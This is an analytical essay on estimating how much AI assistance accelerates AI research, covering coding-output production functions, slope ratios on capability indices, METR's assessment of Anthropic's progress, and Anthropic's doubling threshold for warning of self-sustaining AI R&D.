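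In both Anthropic's test and NanoGPT, a model tries to speed up training code and is scored automatically. Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup in Anthropic's test, while Opus 4.8 achieved a 1.5% speedup in NanoGPT. The models differ, but most of the gap surely comes from the starting code, since people had already made NanoGPT about 30 times faster. NanoGPT is therefore probably the better guide to a lab's main training code, which experts have worked on for years, while Anthropic's test is a better guide to new code written for a single experiment.

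METR's results are also becoming dated. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by 18 models on a related contest for optimizers, the parts of training code that adjust the model. Fable 5's best run closed 81.7% of the gap that Prime Intellect measured, compared with 39.4% for Opus 4.8. These percentages can't be converted into an expenditure horizon, and taking the best of several runs raises every model's score. Still, a similar test of Fable 5 would probably give a higher horizon than METR found for Opus 4.8.

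### From a test score to a lab's progress

A model that fails at whole projects may still speed researchers up greatly. The essay *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* lists tasks a model could help with even if it had no research talent: turning instructions into code, running experiments and fixing small failures, checking for suspicious logic, spotting odd data, and watching training runs. Labs can train models for these tasks more easily than for research as a whole, because they can generate many examples with known answers or record their own staff at work.

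Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 hours, 60 on engineering and 40 on choosing experiments and interpreting results. If an agent cuts the researcher's engineering time to 6 hours, the project takes 46 hours and the researcher is 2.2 times as fast. The same agent working alone might produce only papers that reviewers reject.

The essay's title is too strong, however, because tests of independent research show which parts people still have to do, and those parts limit the speedup. In this example, the 40 hours of judgement cap it at 2.5 times, however good the agent becomes at engineering.

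METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) offers some direct evidence that a model can help people more than its solo results suggest. In this pilot, METR randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight working hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training) a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. Yet Fable 5 had made almost no progress by itself in Epoch AI's test, although that task was very different. METR's task again had a fixed goal and an easy measure of success, so the gain on open-ended research could be much smaller.

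A model can also score high and still help the lab very little. If a step takes up 5% of a project, making it 52 times faster makes the whole project only about 1.05 times faster. Anthropic's employees already have far more ideas and new tools than the company can pursue. A model that proposed better experiments might mostly add to that backlog, so one that was better at deciding which ideas to drop could be worth more.

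Models also tend to do better on tests than on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with company figures for the length of task that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a person would take. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the benchmark figures from models' general scores, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but that alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

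Epoch AI found a smaller gap when it tested models on its own staff's regular tasks, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. A month later, newer models still fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Work that meets two-thirds of the requirements might save staff most of the time a task takes, or none of it, depending on how hard the rest is to fix.

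An average score can also hide where a model is useful. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). A lab could benefit a lot from giving agents the checks and leaving the coding to its engineers, but it couldn't learn that from one overall score.

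A lab can learn more by testing people and models on the same problem. It could take a question that one team has just answered and keep the answer out of its models' training data. It could then give the question to a model alone, researchers without AI, and researchers with the model, all on the same budget. If the model fails alone but researchers using it finish in half the time of those without it, its solo score understates its value. If the model does as well alone as the researchers do, the lab should check whether its projects are finishing sooner, since review or waiting for chips may still be holding them up.

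## Work out what faster coding means for research

Coding agents mainly speed up coding, so the rest of a researcher's work limits the gain. If a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week coding and an agent makes the coding instant, output can at most double, because each project still needs the same amount of other work.

If coding takes a share β of a researcher's time, faster coding can raise output by a factor of at most 1/(1 − β). This limit is called Amdahl's law. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that it had already reached a form of it, because its staff were producing so much code that human review had become a new bottleneck.

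The limit of 2 assumes that every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, but real research is more flexible. Someone who can code very quickly may run twenty versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Economists describe this trade-off with a production function, a formula that gives total output from the amount of each input. Choosing a formula means assuming how easily one input can replace another.

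### Eight times the code

In July 2026 Kwa used production functions to estimate researcher uplift from the eightfold rise in code per engineer at Anthropic. The simplest version uses the Cobb-Douglas function:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

The hypothetical researcher whose week was worth the square root of documents times pull requests had a function of this kind, with β = 0.5. People with this function who divide their time well spend a share β of it on coding both before and after they get AI. The amount of other work therefore stays the same, and if code output rises by a factor M,

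researcher uplift = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is √8, or 2.83. This is above the bottleneck limit of 2 because extra code can make up for some of the other work.

The value of β matters a lot, and 0.5 is a guess. Kwa chose it because it was roughly the median of the values people found reasonable. If researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, the uplift would be 1.87, and if they spent 70%, it would be 4.29. The uplift exceeds 2 only if they spent more than a third of their time coding. Anthropic could narrow this range considerably by working out how its researchers spent their time in 2024.

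### How easily code replaces other work

Cobb-Douglas is one case of a more general formula, the CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"):

research output = [β × code^ρ + (1 − β) × other work^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. At σ = 0 neither can replace the other, as in the bottleneck argument. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, and at higher values a lot of code can make up for very little other work. Demirer and colleagues used the same kind of function when they estimated an elasticity of 0.25 for software projects.

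Two equations connect code output to researcher uplift U, where g is the factor by which AI speeds up each hour of coding:

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

An evaluator who has measured M can choose a value of σ and solve for g and U. With β = 0.5, the results are:

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding, if M = 8 | Share of time spent coding, if M = 8 | Researcher uplift, if M = 8 | Researcher uplift, if M = 45 |
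|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 | 3.7 |
| 0.7 | 12.5 | 32% | 2.80 | 4.9 |
| 1.0 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 70% | 2.86 | 9.6 |
| 2.0 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 12.2 |

For an eightfold rise in code, the uplift barely depends on σ, because the larger the gain per hour of coding, the fewer hours it applies to. When σ is low, code is a poor replacement for other work, so researchers shift their time away from coding. At σ = 0.5 they code for only about 7 hours a week, so each hour has to yield 23 times as much code as before, but they have 33 hours for other work instead of 20. At σ = 2 they code for 33 hours, and each hour needs to yield only 4.8 times as much.

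The cancellation is partly luck. Kwa derives an approximation for values of σ near 1:

change in ln U ≈ β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The bracket is zero when ln M = 2, which means M = e², or about 7.4. Anthropic's figure of 8 happens to be close to that. At M = 8 the bracket is 0.08, and multiplying it by β(1 − β), or 0.25, gives 0.02. Raising σ by one unit would therefore change the uplift by only about 2%.

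This is a good reason to measure total code rather than the time individual coding tasks take. If an evaluator knew only that each hour of coding yielded eight times as much code, the uplift could range from 2.2 at σ = 0.5 to 4.5 at σ = 2.

An eightfold rise also seems to rule out a strict bottleneck. If projects needed code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers could use at most twice as much code. Kwa concludes that σ is at least 0.5, because a lower value would mean that researchers spent less than 17% of their time coding and produced more than 23 times as much code per hour of coding.

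But this conclusion depends on researchers writing only code that is worth their time. If they write much more than that, σ could be well below 0.5 and the gain could be close to the bottleneck limit. We can't tell from the amount of code which explanation is right.

### Forty-five times the code

Anthropic's figure for the third quarter of 2026, over 45 times the 2024 level, is a test of the method. With β = 0.5, Cobb-Douglas gives an uplift of √45, or about 6.7. This result is no longer robust to the choice of σ, because the sensitivity to σ rises from 0.02 to 0.86. Raising σ from 1 to 1.1 would now change the uplift by about 9%, compared with 0.2% before. The uplift ranges from 3.7 to 12.2 for σ between 0.5 and 2.

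Both ends of that range are hard to believe. At the low end, researchers would spend 4% of their time coding and produce 550 times as much code per hour. At the high end, they would spend 96% of their time coding. Even the middle figure would mean researchers' output had more than doubled in one quarter.

The formula requires the growth in useful code, and much of the added code was probably worth little. The later figure may also cover more kinds of code. For both reasons, the figure is poor evidence that researcher uplift was anywhere near 6.7.

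### How much of the new code counts

The eightfold figure could have the same problem, because some code matters much more than the rest and AI probably speeds up the important code less. Kwa tries a version with two kinds of code, in which the gain on high-stakes code is the cube root of the gain on low-stakes code. For example, if AI makes low-stakes code 8 times as fast, it makes high-stakes code twice as fast. The uplift then falls to between 2.33 and 2.66, depending on the share of coding time researchers used to spend on low-stakes code.

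AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, 10 developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and added about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing the 8-fold rise in code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise, which gives an uplift of 2.09 with Cobb-Douglas and 1.84 to 2.08 with two kinds of code.

Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the eightfold figure by much more than a factor of two. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, then 5.8 times and 8 times in the next two quarters. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and the newer models don't seem much wordier than the older ones. But researchers who produce code this fast may stop reading it, and so not notice if it becomes bloated. A lab could check by having a model delete every unnecessary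 line from samples of old and new code, running tests to confirm the programs still work, and comparing how much each sample shrank.

Some new code does something new but barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. These Cadillac tasks still have some value. Most METR staff are less than 25 times as fast at them with AI. If they spend their time sensibly, an hour on such a task with AI must be worth at least an hour of their usual work, so the code is worth at least 1/25, or 4%, as much as ordinary code that takes as long to write by hand. That minimum is too low to narrow the estimate much. If half of the code at Anthropic were worth only 4% as much as the rest, the eightfold rise would shrink to 4.2-fold and the uplift to about 2.

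People may not spend their time sensibly, either. Writing code with agents can be fun, and the equations count time spent on something enjoyable as if it were spent on something valuable. Kwa expects this problem to grow as AI gets better, whereas the effect of wordiness should stay more constant.

Other considerations point to a higher uplift. The calculation assumes that AI speeds up only coding. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Code output was also growing so quickly that it may have passed ten times the old level by the end of June, which would give an uplift of 3.16.

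Weighing these considerations, Kwa arrives at a central estimate of about 2.5, but others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who worked on METR's developer trials, finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on one measure. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of the code has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold. The uplift would then be about 1.6, almost the same as the 1.55 that Greenblatt guessed by other means. Rush also thinks Kwa gives too little weight to which employees the average covers.

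Rush's objection is strong because it doesn't need extreme assumptions. A factor of 1.5 for wordiness is lower than Kwa's own central figure. Demirer and colleagues' results for public software are another reason for caution. The 17.3-fold rise in lines of code would give an uplift of 4.2 with β = 0.5, but releases rose by only 30%. Even allowing for the difference between software releases and research, an uplift of 1.5 seems about as plausible as one of 2.5 for Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026, and we can't tell from the code figures which is closer.

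### From faster researchers to a faster lab

Research also needs computing power. Greenblatt's formula gives labour an exponent of 0.55, so an uplift of 2.83 accelerates R&D by a factor of 1.77, and an uplift of 1.6 accelerates it by a factor of about 1.3.

In the article for Redwood Research, Greenblatt treats any exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 as somewhat plausible. Doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5 if the exponent is 0.55. It would take an uplift of 2.7 if the exponent were 0.7, and 10 if it were 0.3.

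One way to estimate the exponent is from a lab's spending. A sensible lab would shift money between staff and chips until an extra dollar spent on either brought the same progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that the exponent on each input then equals its share of spending. The paper cites a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. An exponent of one-third would mean that doubling the pace takes an eightfold uplift. But the cost of training particular models isn't a lab's whole research budget, and the shares have probably changed since 2024. If a lab doesn't divide its money well, its spending shows only what it believes about the value of each input.

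Greenblatt's formula also treats AI as if it made people faster at everything, while coding agents mostly help with code. A reader pointed out in a comment on the Redwood Research article that people who worked faster without AI would write less code than people with agents, and would do more other work. A lab with faster people and a lab with agents could therefore have the same uplift but do different research. If the lab with agents runs more experiments, it may run short of chips sooner.

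Research can speed up quickly even when R&D acceleration from AI is low. Kwa gives an example in which a lab's computing power grows eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.5. The lab's research would then be about five times as fast, but AI's own contribution would barely be a doubling.

This matters for Anthropic's safety rules, which count it as a dramatic acceleration if AI doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic excludes growth in staff and computing power because it wants to detect AI development speeding itself up. The exclusion is reasonable for that purpose, but Anthropic's models could improve several times as fast as before while the company stays below its threshold.

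### What it would take to double progress

In the system card that reported the fourfold gain from its staff poll, Anthropic also estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe." In a Redwood Research article, Greenblatt interprets this as an uplift of about 40x and argues that it would far more than double the pace of progress.

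The article also gives Greenblatt's own estimate of about 5, and attributes a figure of about 8 to the model used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If progress is simply proportional to researcher uplift raised to some power, that power is ln 2 divided by the log of the uplift needed:

| Estimate | Uplift needed to double progress | Implied exponent on labour |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa | About 3.5 | 0.55 |
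| Redwood Research | About 5 | 0.43 |
| AI Futures Project, according to Redwood Research | About 8 | 0.33 |
| Anthropic, as Redwood Research reads it | About 40 | 0.19 |

Kwa and Greenblatt both use an exponent of 0.55, but Kwa asks when research will go twice as fast, while Greenblatt asks when the models will improve twice as fast. Greenblatt attributes about a third of that improvement to bigger training runs, which faster researchers don't speed up. A fourfold uplift makes research about 2.15 times as fast, so models improve roughly 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3). Doubling the rate of improvement requires research to go 2.5 times as fast, which takes a 5.3-fold uplift.

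Anthropic's figure is harder to explain, because the company hasn't published its calculation. It may believe that computing power limits research much more tightly than Cobb-Douglas allows. If the weights on labour and computing power stay at 0.55 and 0.45, but the elasticity of substitution is 0.47 instead of 1, the uplift needed to double the pace of research rises from 3.5 to 40. At an elasticity of 0.4, no uplift would double the pace without more computing power.

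Diminishing returns could also explain part of the gap, because keeping up a doubled pace for years takes a larger uplift than reaching it briefly. Greenblatt estimates how much faster research would go at a given moment and leaves out the tendency for discoveries to get harder. Anthropic mentions that tendency as a reason doubling productivity would fall far short of doubling progress.

A third possibility is that the 40 is a survey answer rather than a true uplift. If staff answered 4 when the real gain was 1.55, and they always exaggerate by the same proportion, an answer of 40 would mean a real gain of 15.5. Greenblatt would accept the claim more readily if Anthropic meant only that its survey result, which may mostly reflect impressions, would have to reach 40.

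Greenblatt's complaint that the fourfold claim was vague matters because a true fourfold gain would speed up progress 1.75-fold, bringing Anthropic close to its own threshold. Greenblatt would then also cut the expected wait for AI that automates coding from about four years to 1.3. Greenblatt asks Anthropic either to publish the model behind its estimate, even informally, or to let outsiders review it privately. The request is fair because Anthropic relied on that model to judge that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold.

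Existing data can't show who is right about computing power. Cunningham and colleagues describe an inconclusive attempt to estimate, from changes in relative prices, how well labour and computing power replace each other in AI research. The best evidence would come from giving teams random amounts of staff and computing power, but that is expensive. As a cheaper option, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

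Doubling may be too small a change for that survey to be useful. With twice the researchers, progress would rise by 46% under Greenblatt's formula and by 37% with an elasticity of 0.47, and few managers could tell those apart. With ten times the researchers, it would rise 3.5-fold under Greenblatt's formula but only 1.9-fold with the 0.47 elasticity. A lab should therefore ask about tenfold changes too, although managers have less experience on which to base those answers.

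### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

Doubling is a convenient threshold, but reaching it doesn't show whether each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring the next one sooner. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would keep accelerating without more staff or computing power if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised a lab's research productivity by at least 15%. The index combines many benchmarks into a single score.

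Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model available when Claude Code came out in February 2025. If researcher uplift rose from 1 to 4 over those 16 points, each point added about 9%, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. A rise to 2.5 would mean about 6% a point. Both figures overstate the effect on the lab's overall research, because research also depends on computing power.

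This suggests that AI research was not yet speeding itself up in a self-sustaining way, even if Anthropic's staff were right about the fourfold gain. But 9% is an average, and recent points have probably added more than earlier ones. The 15% threshold is also rough. For example, it assumes that research inputs tripled each year, but Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026.

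## Check whether the lab's overall progress has sped up

An evaluator can check whether the lab's models are improving faster than they used to, without guessing how coding turns into research progress. The models' scores already reflect any bottleneck in review, staff or chips. But things other than AI can also make models improve faster, so the evaluator has to work out how much of the speedup AI caused.

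### How to compare the slopes

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by combining many benchmarks with item response theory, a method for scoring exams in which students answer different questions:

expected score on a benchmark = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Software finds the values that best fit all the known results, so the models don't all need to be tested on the same benchmarks.

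Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, called the AECI. According to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

With an index in hand, the evaluator can follow these steps:

1. Score the lab's successive models, including unreleased ones, and date each one.
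2. Choose a date when the pace may have changed.
3. Fit a line that can bend at that date.
4. Divide the later slope by the earlier one.
5. Repeat with other dates, benchmarks and selections of models.
6. Estimate how much of the change AI caused.

The line in step 3 has this equation:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − d)

Here t is time, d is the chosen date, b is the old pace and b + c is the new pace. The slope ratio is 1 + c/b. If a lab's models used to gain 15 points a year and now gain 29, the ratio is 1.93, so they now gain almost as much in one year as they used to gain in two.

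The ratio is meaningful only if a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point at the bottom. Suppose the length of task that models can complete grows tenfold every year, from 1 hour to 10 to 100. The gain is 9 hours in the first year and 90 in the second, which looks like a tenfold acceleration even though the number of doublings per year hasn't changed. Index points avoid this obvious distortion, but nobody can prove they are evenly spaced.

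### What METR found at Anthropic

METR applied this method at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026, in the assessment discussed earlier, and estimated that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the assessment in detail. METR's staff, working the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and AI use.

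METR had unusually deep access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which included metrics from different stages of training, scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of AI speedup and forecasts for a future model. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

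METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Analysis | New pace as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, on the AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Figures that would not surprise METR | As low as 1.3 or as high as 3 |

The 95% interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in one analysis. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 is more informative because it shows how much the answer depends on choices that reasonable analysts could make differently. Nearly every choice gives some acceleration, but at the low end there is almost none.

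According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers. If the earlier figures were understated, Anthropic has sped up by less than 1.9. If its models are less tuned to benchmarks, the comparison with other developers may be misleading instead. The acceleration looks real, but its size is quite uncertain because METR's published evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

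Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. That makes it less likely that METR chose its analyses to reach a dramatic answer. The conclusion was not unanimous, however, as Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes it to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

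### A single jump can look like acceleration

A bent line will also fit a lab that made one large leap and then returned to its old pace. Suppose a lab's models gain a steady 15 points a year, plus a one-off 6 points from a larger model six months after the chosen date. If the lab finishes a model every three months, a line fitted to the year after the chosen date will rise by about 22 points. The slope ratio would be almost 1.5 even though the underlying pace never changed.

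Anthropic's public models fit that story fairly well. Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, is larger than the Opus models before it. By Anthropic's calculation, it scored 5.8 points above the earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model released soon afterwards, was only 1 point above the trend.

Data on unreleased models best answer this objection. Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a step change and the pace was otherwise unchanged, but that METR's data on unreleased models rule this out. An earlier Anthropic system card put the slope ratio at about 1.7 without including the latest models.

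A mixture of the two is still possible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with different selections of models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the data well. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points away from them, which is about three weeks of progress at the new pace. dprkay thinks they are versions of the same underlying models. If so, they add less independent evidence than two separate models would.

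The difference matters for forecasts. A lab that has permanently moved to 1.9 times its old pace will gain about 29 points next year, while one that moved to 1.63 times its old pace and had a lucky jump will gain about 25. The present data can't distinguish these cases, but more models from the same lab would make that possible within a year or so.

### How much of the change AI caused

METR's guess that AI explains about 80% of the current acceleration refers to the extra speed rather than to all progress. If models improve at R times the old pace, and AI accounts for a share s of the increase, the pace due to AI alone is:

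1 + s × (R − 1)

With R = 1.9 and s = 0.8, AI would have raised the pace to 1.72 times the old one, and everything else would account for the remaining 0.18. The table shows how much depends on the two uncertain numbers:

| Overall pace | AI explains 80% of the increase | AI explains half of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 2.8 | 2.44 | 1.90 |

These figures are rough, because METR's 80% describes the acceleration in autumn 2026 and the 1.9 is an average over the preceding year.

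To estimate the share, an evaluator should check whether each of the other inputs started growing faster around the same time. An input that grows steadily can't explain an acceleration, however much it contributes to progress. METR is confident that training compute did not grow fast enough to explain the acceleration. This matters because bigger training runs are the most obvious alternative explanation.

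It doesn't cover the computing power that researchers use for experiments, on which Tadepalli based the objection that AI's share is below half. Staff growth is another possible explanation. METR reviewed Anthropic's headcount, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that the workforce kept growing at about the same rate. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

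The interviews suggest that AI plays a large role, but they don't show that it works alone. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions could come soon. So any present gain must come mostly from AI helping people. But interviews have the same weakness as surveys, because people who misjudge how much AI speeds up a task may also misjudge how much it speeds up a lab.

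Coding output gives an independent estimate of AI's effect, and it is lower. Under Greenblatt's conversion, researcher uplift would have to be about 3.8 for AI alone to make models improve 1.72 times as fast, but the coding data supported an uplift of roughly 1.5 to 2.5 for spring 2026. Cotra, who also allows for discoveries getting harder, thinks doubling the pace may require an uplift of about 10, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. Either uplift rose very quickly over the summer, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks, or some of both.

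### The speedup of 2024

Researchers can test a method by trying it on a period when the suspected cause was absent. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. It also found that METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task that models can complete, accelerated by 40% in October 2024. Coding agents were not much use then, so they can't have been the cause. Epoch AI points out that both changes roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which labs train by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good answers) to work through a problem before answering.

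A near-doubling of the slope is therefore not evidence of AI help by itself. The blogger nostalgebraist uses this point to object to METR's conclusion, arguing in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models and that Anthropic's showed no such change that year. Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025, as can be seen on the public index, so each lab has sped up once, by a factor of about two. Perhaps Anthropic simply benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did.

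The timing of Anthropic's bend supports this view. In August 2025, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them 50% more productive on average. Even if they were right, research would be only about 1.25 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula, and a new method takes months to reach a finished model. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but claims that AI accounts for most of the acceleration now. For that to be true, the original causes must have weakened while AI replaced them as the main cause.

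Epoch AI's scores for OpenAI offer some support for that. OpenAI's best score rose by 14 points in the seven months from GPT-4o to the full version of o1, its first reasoning model, in December 2024. It rose by just under 10 points in the following year, which was much slower than the initial burst but still faster than before 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the same trend, predicted a similar slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable fraction of labs' computing budgets. If reasoning training gave Anthropic a similar burst in late 2025, it should have faded by the autumn of 2026, and something else would have to explain the continued pace.

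This is only one lab's history, and some of the scores are very uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4o, for example, is about 118 to 131, so the initial burst could have been several points smaller or much larger. nostalgebraist reads the same record as roughly a straight line after the bend. METR may have much better evidence in its estimates of algorithmic progress, but Anthropic redacted those. On the public evidence alone, the objection is strong enough to make the 80% look more like an informed opinion than a measurement.

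### Whether the index measures the right thing

Most benchmark tasks are well specified, with a clear goal and an answer that software can check. These are also the easiest to train on, so a lab can raise its scores quickly without its models improving as much at open-ended work. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, for example, agents did all the engineering but produced papers that the study's graders rejected.

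METR therefore claims only that Anthropic is improving faster at well-specified tasks, and it regards the link to broader ability as uncertain. It also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models already score close to the maximum. The newest models' index scores then depend on the few benchmarks that are still hard, and a change to one of them can alter the slope.

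A second index can show whether the result depends on the choice of index. The time-horizon essay estimates that horizons grew about tenfold a year by early 2026, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. On a logarithmic scale, that is 2.1 times as fast, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months instead of every 7.6. This agrees well with the near-doubling of pace on Epoch AI's index. But the estimate covers the whole field and the earlier acceleration, so it can't confirm a further one at Anthropic. It also relies on tasks with clear answers.

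### Discoveries outside the labs

If AI speeds up research in general, public discoveries should also be arriving faster. In August 2026, METR looked for such a speedup in public records from three fields, treating January 2026 as its most likely start.

Disclosures of software vulnerabilities accelerated sharply. Developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026, 15 of which showed some sign of AI involvement. For OpenSSL, an encryption library, the number rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used grew much more slowly, so the danger has increased less than the number of discoveries.

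Mathematics probably accelerated too, although METR found this hard to measure. Researchers posted 743 new combinatorics papers in July, compared with 377 in January, but a count of papers doesn't show how valuable they are. In 2026, AI also helped solve three problems from well-known lists, which METR regards as weak evidence of acceleration.

The third field, making algorithms more efficient, is closest to what AI labs do, and METR found no clear acceleration there. It tracked seven records, including the NanoGPT speedrun, an image-recognition contest, the chess program Stockfish and commercial optimisation software. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and that rate has not changed recently. AI's five contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun together accounted for a fairly small share of its progress. METR called the result somewhat puzzling, given how many labs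 had announced that AI was finding such improvements for them.

METR suggested several reasons fields might differ. People may have spent much more money on finding vulnerabilities, models may be better suited to it, or the data may be better. Labs may also be finding improvements to AI training that they keep secret. Some have restricted how much the public versions of their models help with such work, as Anthropic did for Fable 5.

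The public records are therefore weak evidence against a speedup at Anthropic, whose researchers have better models and far more chips than the hobbyists working on NanoGPT. They are better evidence that a model can score well on benchmarks without speeding up the search for better algorithms.

### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic treats a doubled pace as an early warning sign in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Cotra summarises the two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026:

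1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. This is plausibly attributable to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

METR objected that Anthropic's February risk report overlooked partial automation. The threshold partly addresses this objection, because a slope ratio can detect the effects of partial automation even if no model could replace a researcher.

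Anthropic's statements about the threshold changed a good deal during 2026:

| Date | Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|
| April | AI's effect on the pace of progress is "well short" of a doubling |
| August, public risk report | AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August, private version | The central estimate is just below 2, and "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor" |
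| Late September | The speedup is at least 1.5 |
| Early November | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |

Anthropic had already measured a steeper slope in April, but attributed it to particular advances that people had made without much help from AI. Anthropic's explanation fits nostalgebraist's account of late 2025, though Anthropic is also the company being measured.

The August report appeared on the 14th and covered February to July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) described Anthropic as increasingly unsure about the risks of its autonomous systems. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low" but was less confident in that rating, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. The rating therefore depended more on evidence about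 the pace of progress.

The private version was less reassuring than the public one, according to Brinsa, although Anthropic thought its own central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR read both versions and used the private figures to calculate a speedup of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's main indicators. It argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

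METR was right about this, because none of these methods can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's later estimate of 1.9 had an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which implies roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio was above 2, before allowing for other ways to analyse the data. A reader told that Anthropic had not reached a factor of two would probably not guess how close it was.

In its formal review, METR found it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold, but agreed that their catastrophic risks were low. These judgements are consistent because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives. Cotra goes further and concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

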